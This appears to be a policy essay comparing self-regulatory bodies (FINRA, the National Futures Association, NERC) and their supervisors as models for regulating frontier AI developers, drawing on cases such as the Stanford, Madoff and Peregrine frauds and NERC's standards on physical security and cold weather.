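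In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office told the Dallas office in a letter that the brokerage's customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates. The bank claimed to have earned at least 12.4 percent a year on its investments from 2000 to 2002, with at least 40 percent of its customers' money in stocks, even though most of the world's stock indices had fallen heavily in those years. The lead examiner in Dallas already suspected the brokerage, but he took the letter to mean that the SEC was handling the fraud, so he stopped looking into it.

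A second examiner, who was not a lawyer, had to judge whether the certificates were securities. Her report left out the $1.5 billion. A lawyer at headquarters discussed the question by phone for about five minutes without being told that the bank was offshore. The examination ended in a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising.

FINRA's jurisdiction was limited, but its staff treated it as narrower than it was. Bowsher and colleagues accept that the legal status of the certificates was debatable, but point out that FINRA could have used its rule requiring "just and equitable principles of trade", which also covers misconduct that does not involve securities. Its staff could also have checked whether customers were selling shares to buy the certificates, since such sales would have triggered the laws against securities fraud. The staff could not easily get the bank's own records, because FINRA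 has no subpoena power and can demand information only from its members and people connected with them.

FINRA's office in Boca Raton, Florida, by contrast, began investigating the certificates in December 2007 without first settling whether they were securities. Its examiners spent a year asking for details of the bank's investments without getting them, and the office stepped up its efforts only after Bernard Madoff's arrest in December 2008. In January 2009 its examiners led unannounced visits to six branches and learned that only Stanford and one colleague knew where the bank had put most of its $7.2 billion. The SEC sued the following month.

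Most of the evidence points to confusion, inexperience and a fear of losing in court rather than regulatory capture. A former head of the Dallas office had joined Stanford's brokerage as its compliance chief in 2006, but the committee found no sign that he had compromised the examinations. The SEC's record is not much better. It had examined the brokerage in 2004, suspected fraud and had the subpoena power that FINRA lacked, but it did not go to court until more than three years after its letter to the Dallas office.

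### Madoff: what each regulator could see

FINRA's limited jurisdiction mattered more in Madoff's case. He ran a genuine brokerage and a fraudulent investment advisory business within the same firm. FINRA had authority over brokers, but the SEC, not FINRA, enforced the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Madoff kept the advisory business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts and told FINRA it did not exist. The SEC made him register it in 2006. FINRA ran the registration database under a contract with the SEC, but its examiners had no direct access to Madoff's entries.

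FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* reports that FINRA had examined Madoff's brokerage at least every other year for two decades. These routine examinations focused on matters such as the firm's finances and internal controls. Examiners relied almost entirely on what the firm told them, and Madoff lied to them.

There were still clues at Cohmad, a small brokerage that worked from Madoff's offices and received more than 90 percent of its revenue from his firm. Cohmad told FINRA that this money was for sending trades to the New York Stock Exchange. Such fees should rise and fall with the number of trades, but Madoff's firm paid exactly $581,150.17 in each of four months in 2005. Cohmad was in fact bringing investors into the fraud. Bowsher and colleagues think a full inquiry into the payments might have led examiners to the scheme, though they acknowledge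 that they have the benefit of hindsight.

Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq, his brother had been vice chair of the NASD's board, and his son had sat on its appeals council. The committee found no evidence that Madoff's firm had received lenient treatment. This finding is some evidence against favoritism, but deference to a respected colleague would leave little trace in the records.

The SEC, the direct regulator, had authority over both halves of Madoff's business, so its failure is harder to excuse than the SRO's. It made the same basic mistake of trusting the firm's own figures. In a review published by the SEC (2009), consultants found that its examiners had never obtained independent data to check the trading volumes Madoff reported. The consultants repeated parts of the examinations and concluded that such data would probably have exposed the trades as fictitious. SEC staff had also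 closed examinations with many issues unresolved.

The governors recommended a dedicated fraud unit, a database that would show examiners every complaint about a firm, and checks of members' data against outside sources such as banks and auditors. They also asked Congress to give FINRA authority over investment advisers, which Congress has not done. The governors had an obvious interest in enlarging FINRA, but the Madoff case gave them a reasonable argument for it.

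### Advisers who offend again

Frauds on this scale are rare, so they are weak evidence about ordinary misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records on brokers to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints as well as regulatory penalties. At some large firms the share was above 15 percent. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed other offenders.

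This reflects badly on FINRA, which has the power to bar people but evidently left many repeat offenders in business. But it does not show that a government agency would have done better, because the three economists did not compare brokers with a similar profession under direct regulation. The 7 percent also includes only misconduct that somebody detected and recorded, so a stricter regulator might raise the number at first. Researchers could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes the records, which is a point in the system's favor.

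### Too soft or too harsh

*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could use that new label, although by SLCG's analysis at least 13 deserved it. SLCG works for firms involved in securities litigation, so its estimate is not disinterested. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he knew the cases firsthand.

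The long-run figures give the charge some support. From 2004 to 2008, according to Bowsher and colleagues, FINRA and its predecessors expelled 21 firms and barred 433 individuals a year on average. In 2025, FINRA expelled one firm and barred 187 individuals. The number of registered people had fallen by only about 5 percent since the end of 2008, so a smaller workforce cannot explain the decline in bars. FINRA's fines in 2025 were about one cent for every $100 of industry revenue. Better conduct could explain part of this, and FINRA's totals exclude penalties that other authorities impose in cases it refers to them.

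The opposite complaint is that FINRA is a private government that bullies small firms. In 2025 the Washington Examiner ran a case for abolishing it and similar bodies. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer recalls that case in the same publication's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), but he thinks such a body could work for AI if a federal agency reviewed serious penalties before they took effect. After the appeals court sided with Alpine Securities on that point in 2024, FINRA changed its rules on expulsion. In April 2026 a district court rejected the firm's broader challenge.

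FINRA's defenders can cite that outcome as proof that the courts hold it to account, and they can point to its board, where small firms elect as many governors as large ones. In *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, Selig (2026) argued more generally that modern markets are too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone. He chairs the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which relies on its own SRO. To settle whether FINRA is unfair to small firms, one would have to compare the penalties that small and large firms receive for the same offense, because the fact that small firms get punished doesn't show unfairness.

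Both complaints were true of the NASD in the 1990s. It was lenient with market makers and harsh with the small brokerages that annoyed them, because market makers sat on the committees that decided whom to admit and whom to charge. An AI regulator could fail in the same way if a few large developers steered its investigations towards a smaller rival, and the bias would not show up in a count of its total penalties.

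### Reform in the other direction

FINRA's current reforms are meant to make it more efficient and more responsive to its members. Under its FINRA Forward program, it is adopting generative AI for its own regulatory work, alongside the simpler rules and smaller staff described above. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, has called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice", as InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'* reported. The proposed by-law change would give industry a majority on the board.

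FINRA's argument for the change, that it no longer owns Nasdaq, addresses only part of what the SEC found in 1996. Ownership helps explain why the NASD treated wide spreads as a commercial problem in its rivalry with the New York Stock Exchange, but market makers were able to obstruct applicants and throw out complaints against other market makers because they held committee seats. FINRA now has professional hearing officers and staff who can bring cases without a committee's permission, so an industry majority would be less dangerous than it was then, but it would still influence budgets, senior appointments and priorities.

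The Nasdaq affair supports the skeptical view of SROs in Steele's essay for the Roosevelt Institute, because the NASD never looked for the recordings and an agency with subpoena power had to obtain them. The Madoff case shows that public oversight can fail just as badly, even when the agency has all the authority it needs. Steele's conclusion that SROs cannot replace public oversight is therefore sound, but it is compatible with a supervised SRO whose supervisor conducts its own investigations as well as reading the SRO's reports.

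Christie and Schultz could catch the Nasdaq dealers because anyone with the data could study their quotes. A frontier AI developer's internal test results are mostly private, so outsiders could not study them unless the law gave them access.

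## Futures: the National Futures Association and a small supervisor

The National Futures Association (NFA) does for the futures business roughly what FINRA does for stockbroking. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat or oil, at a fixed price on a later date. The NFA's supervisor is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which had about 540 employees in spring 2026. A new agency overseeing frontier AI developers might well be smaller, so the CFTC's experience is a useful guide to how closely a small agency can supervise an SRO.

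Congress created the CFTC in 1974 and, in the same act, added section 17 to the Commodity Exchange Act. Section 17 lets the industry form an association and register it with the CFTC. Industry leaders then spent several years working out the details with Congress, the CFTC and the exchanges. The CFTC registered the NFA in September 1981, and the NFA began work on October 1, 1982, according to *Testimony of Thomas W. Sexton* (2025), by the NFA's chief executive. The NFA is still the only association registered under section 17.

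### How membership became compulsory

Futures firms' obligation to join the NFA comes mainly from two rules that work together. Congress did not impose it directly, but Section 17(m) allows a registered association to adopt compulsory membership rules. In 1983 the CFTC required every futures commission merchant, a firm that takes customers' orders and holds their money, to belong to a registered association. The NFA's Bylaw 1101 restricts NFA members from doing business with non-members that the law requires to register with the CFTC, as summarized in a presentation by the trade group FIA (2019). An adviser who trades futures for clients needs a merchant to carry the trades, so the adviser has to join as well.

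This chain did not cover firms that did not need a merchant. In 2012 the CFTC adopted a membership rule for dealers in swaps, which are private contracts to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. In 2015 another rule closed most of the remaining gap.

Sexton argues that if membership were voluntary, the firms least likely to follow the rules would stay out, or would resign as soon as the NFA tried to discipline them. That seems right, and the NFA's system shows that Congress can let an agency decide how to make firms join. But the obligation to join the NFA is less secure than a broker's duty to join FINRA, which is set by statute, because a later CFTC could repeal its own membership rules.

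### What the CFTC handed over and what it kept

The CFTC delegated the registration of firms and individuals to the NFA more than 40 years ago. The NFA checks applicants' backgrounds, examines members, investigates complaints and punishes violations with penalties up to expulsion. It also reviews the disclosure documents of investment funds that trade derivatives.

Some of the work is highly technical. In 2016 the CFTC gave the NFA the job of approving the mathematical models that certain swap dealers use to calculate collateral, and in 2021 it added the models that dealers use to calculate how much capital they need. Most of these dealers are large banks or their affiliates. According to Sexton, the NFA had little or no experience with swaps before 2010, so an SRO can evidently build expertise in a new field. The drawback is that the CFTC's staff get less practice at this work, which makes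 it harder for them to judge whether the NFA is doing it well.

The CFTC kept direct oversight of the exchanges, which can list new contracts by certifying that they comply with the law. It also brings its own enforcement cases and can cancel an NFA rule or require the NFA to change it. The NFA's board approves a rule change and submits it to the CFTC. Under section 17(j), the NFA can put the change into effect ten days after the CFTC receives it, unless the CFTC decides within that time to review it or the NFA asks for approval. By comparison, the SEC normally has at least 45 days to consider a contested FINRA rule.

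Disciplinary cases follow a path similar to FINRA's, from an NFA panel and appeals committee to the CFTC and then a federal appeals court. CFTC staff can also ask for a review, which matters when a penalty looks too light and the member has no reason to appeal.

The NFA has sometimes been able to act where the CFTC could not. In the early 2000s more than 40 firms registered as futures merchants to sell foreign-currency trades to the public. They made up less than 1 percent of the NFA's members but accounted for over half of its emergency actions. Federal courts held that the trades were not futures contracts, which left the CFTC unable to stop the fraud. The firms were still NFA members, so with the CFTC's approval the NFA imposed its own rules on fraud, capital and conduct on them until Congress acted in 2008. FINRA's staff could have used their broad conduct rule in much the same way against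 Allen Stanford.

The NFA also found a way to deal with brokers who moved from one dishonest firm to another. In the 1990s, when regulators closed a high-pressure sales operation, a related firm often opened soon after with many of the same brokers. The NFA made firms that hired such brokers hold more capital, record their sales calls and submit their advertising for approval. Sexton says that the large operations have disappeared. He has an interest in saying so, but the rule is well designed, because it makes the hiring firm pay for the extra risk.

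### Who pays and who votes

The industry funds the NFA, mainly through membership dues and a fee on futures trades by the public. In January 2018, the NFA raised the fee from one cent to two cents per side (a purchase or a sale), according to AMP Futures' *NFA fee increase from $0.01 per side to $0.02*. The largest swap dealers may have to pay dues of $1 million a year, according to FindKnowDo's *NFA Notice*.

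The increase followed two years of deficits. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *National Futures Association* show that the NFA lost $10.4 million in the year to June 2017. Two years later, with the higher fee in force, annual revenue had risen from $81.5 million to $115.2 million and the NFA had a surplus of $14.1 million. Some of the rise may have come from heavier trading, but the NFA was able to end its deficits by charging an extra cent per side, while the CFTC has to ask Congress for its money.

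The industry also has a majority on the NFA's board. NFA's *2025 Annual Review* (2025) lists 14 directors from member firms and exchanges and eight public representatives. This six-seat lead is larger than the one FINRA's proposed by-laws would create. The chair was the chief executive of a futures broker. The majority leaves the CFTC as the main check on the members, though it does not show that the NFA favors them.

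### Peregrine: the letters that never reached the bank

The NFA was responsible for examining Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa. A futures broker must keep customers' money in separate accounts so that the firm cannot spend it. Russell Wasendorf, Peregrine's owner and chief executive, secretly withdrew customers' money from one such account for about 20 years. When the fraud was discovered in July 2012, roughly $215 million was missing.

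Fox (2012) quotes Wasendorf's confession that he forged each bank statement within a few hours of receiving the real one. He then gave the forgery to Peregrine's accounting department, so the staff who dealt with examiners were working from false figures.

The NFA's examiners did look for evidence outside the firm. They wrote to the bank to confirm the balance, which is a standard check. But they used the address on the forged statements, which led to a post office box that Wasendorf controlled. He intercepted the letters, filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and sent back the reply.

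Peregrine had shown warning signs. In December 1996 the NFA accused it of miscalculating its customer funds and failing to keep enough of them in separate accounts. The NFA also alleged misconduct by Peregrine's brokers. Peregrine's outside auditor was an accountant who practiced alone in an Illinois suburb. The CFTC (2013) later barred her from practicing before it because she had not audited the firm properly. Such a small auditor should have prompted a closer look at a broker that claimed to hold hundreds of millions of dollars, although it was not proof of fraud.

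The fraud collapsed when the NFA moved to electronic confirmation. The examiner sends the request through an online service that has already verified the bank, and the bank replies through the same service. The firm authorizes the exchange but handles neither message, so Wasendorf could no longer forge the bank's reply. On July 9, 2012, he attempted suicide and left a note describing what he had done. Police arrested him four days later, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Fox's presentation came from Confirmation.com, which sells electronic confirmation, but that commercial interest does not affect the point that a forger needs access to the reply.

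The NFA hired a consultancy, Berkeley Research Group, to find out why its audits had failed. The consultants reviewed more than 190,000 documents and interviewed 32 people, according to their account quoted in RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update*. They concluded that the audits had been competent overall and that auditors had "dutifully implemented the appropriate modules", meaning the required sets of checks. The NFA quoted this finding in its response, and Finance Magnates' *NFA Ignores Independent Audit Criticism and Pats Themselves On The Back* attacked the response for dwelling on the praise. If competent auditors followed the procedure and still missed the theft year after year, that suggests a fault in the procedure as well as in the people.

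The consultants made 21 recommendations on matters such as hiring, training and supervision, and urged auditors to be more skeptical. The NFA's board accepted them on January 31, 2013, according to NFA's *National Futures Association adopts recommendations from an independent analysis* (2013).

The larger change was in how the NFA gets its evidence. Since early 2013, the NFA and CME, which runs futures exchanges, have confirmed customer account balances every day directly with the banks and other institutions that hold the money. They compare these balances with each broker's daily report of what it owes its customers. This would have caught Wasendorf's forgeries quickly. The check is weaker against a broker that understates what it owes, because the broker itself still reports that figure.

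This problem would be harder for an AI examiner. A broker's bank keeps its own records of the broker's cash, but a developer's test results usually sit on systems the developer controls. The examiner could run the tests itself or get computing records directly from a cloud provider. It would also have to confirm that the model it tested was the one customers or the developer's own staff would use. Otherwise a developer could supply a specially prepared copy, and a test carried out in good faith would give the wrong answer, much as the examiners' letters to the bank, also sent in good faith, did.

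### How closely the CFTC watches the NFA

According to Investment Executive's account of his plea agreement, Wasendorf sent false reports to both the NFA and the CFTC. A supervisor that relies on the same documents as its SRO is likely to make the same mistakes.

The CFTC also reviews the NFA's work directly. The CFTC (2002) judged the NFA's disciplinary program generally well designed and made four recommendations. The CFTC (2010) found the NFA's registration procedures adequate for the vast majority of applicants but identified nine areas for improvement. These reviews are useful, but the CFTC spends little on them. They cost an average of $606,059 a year in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, according to the CFTC's *Fees for Reviews of the Rule Enforcement Programs of Designated Contract Markets* (2025). That is about 55 cents for every $100 the NFA spent. Well over half of the cost was overhead,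 and the remaining $226,000 or so would pay for only one or two experienced officials. The $606,059 leaves out some phone calls and meetings between the two bodies, so it understates the CFTC's attention to the NFA. The NFA reimburses the cost, but the money goes to the Treasury and doesn't add to the CFTC's budget.

The CFTC Office of the Inspector General (2020) examined the agency's oversight of the NFA for the years 2012 to 2016 and reported that it consisted of daily contact, quarterly meetings, written reviews and the processing of rules. The inspector general suggested that independent accountants examine eight areas of the NFA's work, but the CFTC objected (Germaine, 2017). In a separate comment letter, the NFA argued for limiting an outside expert's review of its examination program, partly because CFTC staff already had the expertise. Those staff may well know futures rules better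 than an accountant does, but a small agency also has the most to gain from outside help. The NFA also has its own interest in being reviewed by its usual supervisor.

The CFTC has since shrunk, from 708 full-time employees at the end of fiscal 2024 to about 543 in spring 2026, according to *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves*. It had 437 in 2007, before Congress gave it responsibility for swaps, according to FIA's *The facts speak* (2026).

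| | NFA | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 512 in June 2025 | About 543 in spring 2026 |
| Annual money | $145 million spent in the year to June 2025 | $365 million budget for fiscal 2026 |
| Source of money | Dues and trading fees | Congress |
| Leadership | Board of 22, with 14 from the industry | Five seats for commissioners, four of them vacant in April 2026 |

The CFTC as a whole is therefore slightly larger than the NFA and has a much bigger budget. But it must also oversee exchanges, clearinghouses and prediction markets, where people bet on events, and Congress may add much of the cryptocurrency market. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the staff cuts. She cited a fall in enforcement actions from 58 in fiscal 2024 to 11 in the twelve months after the change of administration.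 The timing fits her suspicion that the cuts weakened enforcement, but the new leaders could also have chosen to bring fewer cases.

CFTC chairman Selig says automation and AI have made the agency more efficient. He has still asked Congress for $410 million and 650 full-time positions in fiscal 2027, which would mean hiring roughly 100 people. He told a House committee that this would leave the agency "adequately staffed", according to FedScoop. The CFTC also wants to charge the industry fees, but the chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee would probably be hard to persuade, according to Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026).

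Meanwhile, the NFA's annual spending has grown by more than a quarter since 2022. The balance between the two bodies can therefore shift towards the NFA without a decision by Congress. With four of the five CFTC seats vacant, a single commissioner had the final say over the NFA's rules and penalties. An NFA rule can take effect after ten days if the CFTC does nothing, so a shortage of staff makes rules more likely to pass without serious review.

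## The power grid: NERC and reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the rules meant to keep the high-voltage grid from failing. Its US supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), can reject a rule or order NERC to write one but, unlike the SEC, cannot write one itself. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) lists NERC among the precedents for an AI regulator. The electricity industry is also a useful precedent because it relied on voluntary rules for decades before Congress made them binding.

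### Why voluntary rules gave way to binding ones

NERC began in 1968 as a council of utilities, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces its history. First and Faugust wrote in their own names, but both are lawyers at FERC, so they know the system mainly from the supervisor's side. The council published reliability criteria and relied on peer pressure to get utilities to follow them. This made some sense because utilities share a network, and a failure at one can spread to its neighbors. But the shared network also gave each utility a reason to leave the expense to others. Trimming trees along a power line costs the owner money every year, while much of the damage from a blackout falls on other companies and their customers.

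In the late 1990s an industry panel and a government task force each concluded that peer pressure would not be enough once electricity companies had to compete. Both wanted an organization that could enforce its rules, and NERC borrowed heavily from the SEC's system of SROs to design one. In February 1999 its board approved draft legislation. Trade groups for utilities, power producers and large customers supported the draft, and several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

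On August 14, 2003, power failed across parts of eight states and Ontario. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. First and Faugust estimate the economic losses at roughly $10 billion.

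Engineers summed up the causes of the 2003 blackout as "trees, tools, and training". Branches touched power lines, operators lacked working alarms and other tools to see what was happening, and their training had not prepared them to react in time. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) adds a shortage of reactive power, which keeps voltage steady, in the area served by the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that the investigators found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts.

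The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), concluded that the blackout had been preventable. Companies had broken NERC's existing rules, and these violations had contributed directly to the blackout. The industry therefore knew at least some of what it should have been doing, but nobody could punish a company for breaking the rules. The report's first recommendation was to make compliance with reliability standards mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations.

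Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in August 2005, six and a half years after NERC's board approved its proposal. The act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using NERC's text almost word for word. NERC and its members had drafted the terms of their own supervision, which may help explain why FERC got less power over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

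### Who must comply and who pays

Section 215 (*Electric reliability* in the U.S. Code) applies to all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, which consists of the interconnected high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. The system excludes the local lines that deliver power to homes.

NERC registers companies based on what they do and how large they are. One threshold covers individual generating units above a certain size. NERC can also register a company that falls below the thresholds if it is material to the grid's reliability. An AI statute could add a similar clause to a threshold based on computing power. Companies can appeal their registration within NERC and then to FERC, but NERC and its regional bodies have handled only about 35 such appeals since 2007. For years the register held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies, according to First and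 Faugust. It passed 1,800 after FERC pressed NERC to add more owners of wind and solar plants.

Electricity users pay for NERC. Section 215 requires it to divide its charges fairly among them, and FERC approves its budget every year. The blackout task force had asked for a funding system that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversees. Charging electricity users protects that independence better than membership fees would, because a utility that resents a fine can't threaten to withhold its contribution. But millions of customers each pay a small amount, so few have much reason to check how NERC spends the money.

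NERC's board must also be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, though these companies have a say in choosing it. NERC's members influence it mainly through committees and a vote on every standard, whereas FINRA's members hold seats on its board.

Six regional bodies do most of the auditing and enforcement under agreements that FERC must approve. Their boards can consist of independent directors, a balance of industry groups, or a mixture of the two. NERC has to make sure the regional bodies treat companies consistently.

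NERC also works across borders, because the American grid is connected to Canada's and to part of Mexico's. FERC's approval makes a standard binding only in the United States, and Canadian authorities recognize NERC through their own arrangements. A single private body can therefore work under several governments, which would be much harder for an American agency.

### How a standard is made

A standard starts with a request to NERC's Standards Committee, which appoints a team of specialists to draft it. Many of the specialists work for companies that will have to comply, and the industry has complained about the time drafting takes from their regular jobs. The team publishes a draft for comment and revises it. The draft then goes to a vote and normally needs two-thirds approval.

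The vote is weighted by segment, a type of participant such as transmission owners, generators or large customers. Suppose only two segments vote, with equal weight. A hundred transmission owners vote 90 to 10 for a draft, and 20 large customers vote 12 to 8 against it. On a simple count, 98 of the 120 voters, or 82 percent, approve. But the weighted result is the average of 90 percent and 40 percent, which is 65 percent, so the draft narrowly fails. Weighting stops the most numerous type of company from outvoting everyone else, but it also lets a small group hold up a standard that most voters want.

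If the draft passes, NERC's board votes on it and sends it to FERC. The standard binds American companies only after FERC approves it, whereas rules written by FINRA and the National Futures Association can take effect if their supervisors do nothing.

Companies that know the equipment can use the ballot to catch unworkable rules, but they can also use it to weaken rules that would cost them money. FERC foresaw this in 2006, when it warned NERC not to submit compromises based on the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice. Fear of penalties can also slow drafting. In 2024 NERC told FERC that it planned a grace period after some new standards take effect, so that companies would worry less about penalties and agree sooner.

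In 2007 NERC had expected to finish most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. By 2010 the average was 21.7 months.

### What FERC can and cannot do

FERC may approve a standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC about a standard's effect on competition. This exception is sensible because established companies could otherwise disguise a barrier to newcomers as an engineering requirement.

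If FERC rejects any part of a standard, it has to remand the whole standard. In 2020, for instance, FERC ruled on NERC's proposal to remove two requirements from a standard on electrical equipment ratings. It agreed to removing one but not the other, so it had to send back the entire standard.

By 2025 FERC had remanded only three new or revised standards, along with three of NERC's interpretations and one definition. It usually approves a flawed standard and separately orders NERC to improve it, so that some rule is in force while the work continues. When NERC submitted its first 107 standards, FERC approved 83 and held the other 24 until it received more information. It also ordered changes to 56 of the approved standards, in more than 330 directives. By March 2016 FERC had issued 819 directives in total, and NERC had dealt with 773 of them.

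FERC's directives to NERC make the ban on FERC writing standards less restrictive than it sounds. Companies complained that the directives were so detailed that they left NERC little to decide. FERC replied that NERC could always propose a different solution if it worked equally well. NERC does have that freedom, but it has to prove to FERC's satisfaction that its alternative is as good.

A harder problem arose when the industry voted against changes that FERC had ordered. By 2010 NERC had responded to only about 15 percent of the directives on its first set of standards, and voters had delayed at least one project indefinitely. In March of that year FERC ordered NERC to change its procedures. NERC and several trade groups objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards, and some argued that NERC only had to consider a directive. FERC answered that NERC had to respond to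 its directives but could choose how.

Under a 2011 change to NERC's rules, the board can step in if the ordinary process fails to produce a standard that meets a FERC order. It can return the draft to the Standards Committee with instructions. It can also hold a technical conference and then a new vote, in which 60 percent approval is enough. As a last resort, it can have the committee or NERC's management prepare a draft.

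The board first used these powers in 2024, for a standard on inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid. At least a dozen of NERC's reports had described groups of such plants cutting their output after a routine fault elsewhere. FERC had set a deadline of November 2024 for the first standards, but a draft failed several ballots because voters disagreed about exceptions for older plants that would be very expensive to upgrade. NERC held a conference in September and revised the draft. The revised version passed a final ballot, and NERC submitted it on time. The prospect of the board stepping in probably helped the voters reach agreement, though the conference also gave the drafters useful advice.

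Section 215 lets FERC take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to enforce its orders, so Thomas's view that FERC cannot punish an inadequate response seems too strong. But punishing NERC would not produce a standard, and FERC has no power to write one itself. The supervisor Thomas proposes for AI would solve this problem because it could write the rule itself.

### Substation security and cold weather

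In 2013 gunmen attacked the Metcalf electrical substation in California. In March 2014 FERC, acting on its own initiative, gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard for the physical security of critical equipment. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard the same year.

NERC took much longer to act on cold weather. After a freeze cut power in the Southwest in 2011, investigators recommended better protection for power plants, and NERC began work on a standard. In July 2013 one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a "low priority". It thought the freeze had caused only isolated effects on the grid and that NERC's guidelines were an adequate response. NERC then dropped the project, which First and Faugust call perhaps one of its "most regrettable missteps". After another cold spell in 2014, NERC again relied on voluntary measures such as guidelines and training.

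NERC returned to the subject after a third cold spell in 2018, but it had not finished a standard when extreme cold hit Texas in February 2021. Grid operators had to cut off customers to keep the system from collapsing, in the largest controlled power cut in American history. Hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June, and FERC approved them in August.

| | Physical security | Cold weather |
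|---|---|---|
| Event that exposed the problem | Metcalf attack, 2013 | Southwest freeze, 2011 |
| NERC's early response | Prepared a standard once FERC ordered one | Started a standard, then dropped it after a committee ranked the risk low in 2013 |
| FERC's deadline for a first standard | 90 days, set in March 2014 | None |
| NERC submitted a standard | Within the 90 days | June 2021 |
| FERC approved it | 2014 | August 2021 |
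| Time from event to approval | Less than two years | About ten years |

FERC's deadline best explains why the security standard was finished so quickly. NERC's process included a ballot in both cases, so the ballot alone can't explain why the cold-weather standard took ten years. First and Faugust say the first cold-weather project ended because of the committee's ranking, not a lost vote. The project stopped because NERC misjudged the danger and FERC did not overrule it, though FERC could have ordered a standard at any time.

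The two cases differed in more than the deadline. The security standard concerned critical equipment, while the cold-weather standards required spending by the owners of many ordinary power plants, some of whom wanted a guaranteed way to recover the cost. A deadline might have produced a slower or weaker result for cold weather. FERC also sets deadlines for problems it already considers urgent, and NERC would probably work faster on those even without a deadline. Still, the difference between 90 days and the usual two years is large enough to suggest that the deadline had some effect.

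Voluntary guidance did not protect enough plants in the meantime. A survey found that in 2019, eight years after the first freeze, a third of the owners and operators that responded still had no provisions for winter weather.

FERC approved a second set of standards in 2023 but ordered NERC to tighten them within a year. They gave owners up to 60 months to install freeze protection at existing plants and let them exempt themselves on vaguely defined technical, commercial or operational grounds. FERC wanted a shorter period, objective criteria for exemptions and somebody to review them. In January 2025, with FERC pressing for action and the ordinary process holding up the improved standard, NERC's board used its special powers for a second time to get it finished.

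These cases suggest that a supervisor needs its own way to spot dangers as well as the power to set deadlines. FERC's deadline worked in 2014 because FERC had decided that substations needed protection. The same power did not help with cold weather while FERC accepted NERC's view that guidelines were enough.

### Penalties, appeals and cyber security

NERC's regional bodies find violations through audits, spot checks and reports from the companies themselves. A penalty must reflect the seriousness of the violation and any effort to fix it promptly. In 2025, FERC could impose a maximum penalty of about $1.58 million per violation per day, and NERC's guidelines set a somewhat lower limit.

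NERC has to send each penalty to FERC with a record of the case. The company then has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and the penalty can take effect on the 31st day. FERC can also start a review on its own, and it may uphold, change or cancel the penalty. A review doesn't suspend the penalty unless FERC orders a suspension. A company that loses at FERC can go to a federal appeals court. FERC can also penalize companies directly.

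Very few cases go through all these stages. Of 1,025 violations in one set of public filings from 2011 to 2020, all but 44 ended in settlements. By 2025 FERC had conducted only one completely fresh review of a disputed penalty, which was for $52,000. This could mean that NERC's penalties are fair, or that most companies would rather pay than fight. FERC can also be involved in the largest cases. Florida Power & Light, for example, agreed to pay $25 million in a settlement with NERC and FERC over a 2008 blackout.

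In its early years, NERC struggled with paperwork because it demanded much the same documentation for trivial violations as for dangerous ones. This uniform treatment was meant to be fair, but it took staff away from the problems most likely to cause a blackout. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, and that year FERC added to the work by deciding to examine settlements as closely as other penalties. In October 2009, NERC cleared part of the backlog with a single filing to FERC that contained 564 proposed penalties, mostly for older and relatively minor violations. NERC has since concentrated its audits and enforcement on the violations that pose the greatest risk.

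Congress explicitly included cyber security in section 215. FERC approved NERC's first full set of cyber standards in 2008 and ordered 106 changes to them at the same time. In 2016 it ordered a supply-chain standard to address the risk of utilities buying compromised equipment or software. Companies that break the cyber standards face the same range of penalties as for other violations, but FERC allows NERC to withhold details that could endanger the grid. Withholding them is reasonable because an attacker could use a description of an unrepaired weakness, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge whether the penalties are adequate. An AI regulator would face the same problem with dangerous capabilities.

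### Data centers as members

NERC's newest task is to regulate the data centers that the AI industry runs on. A large data center can change its power demand within seconds, faster than grid operators can respond. In March 2026 NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, told FERC that data centers in Virginia and Texas had reacted to grid disturbances and made them worse, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

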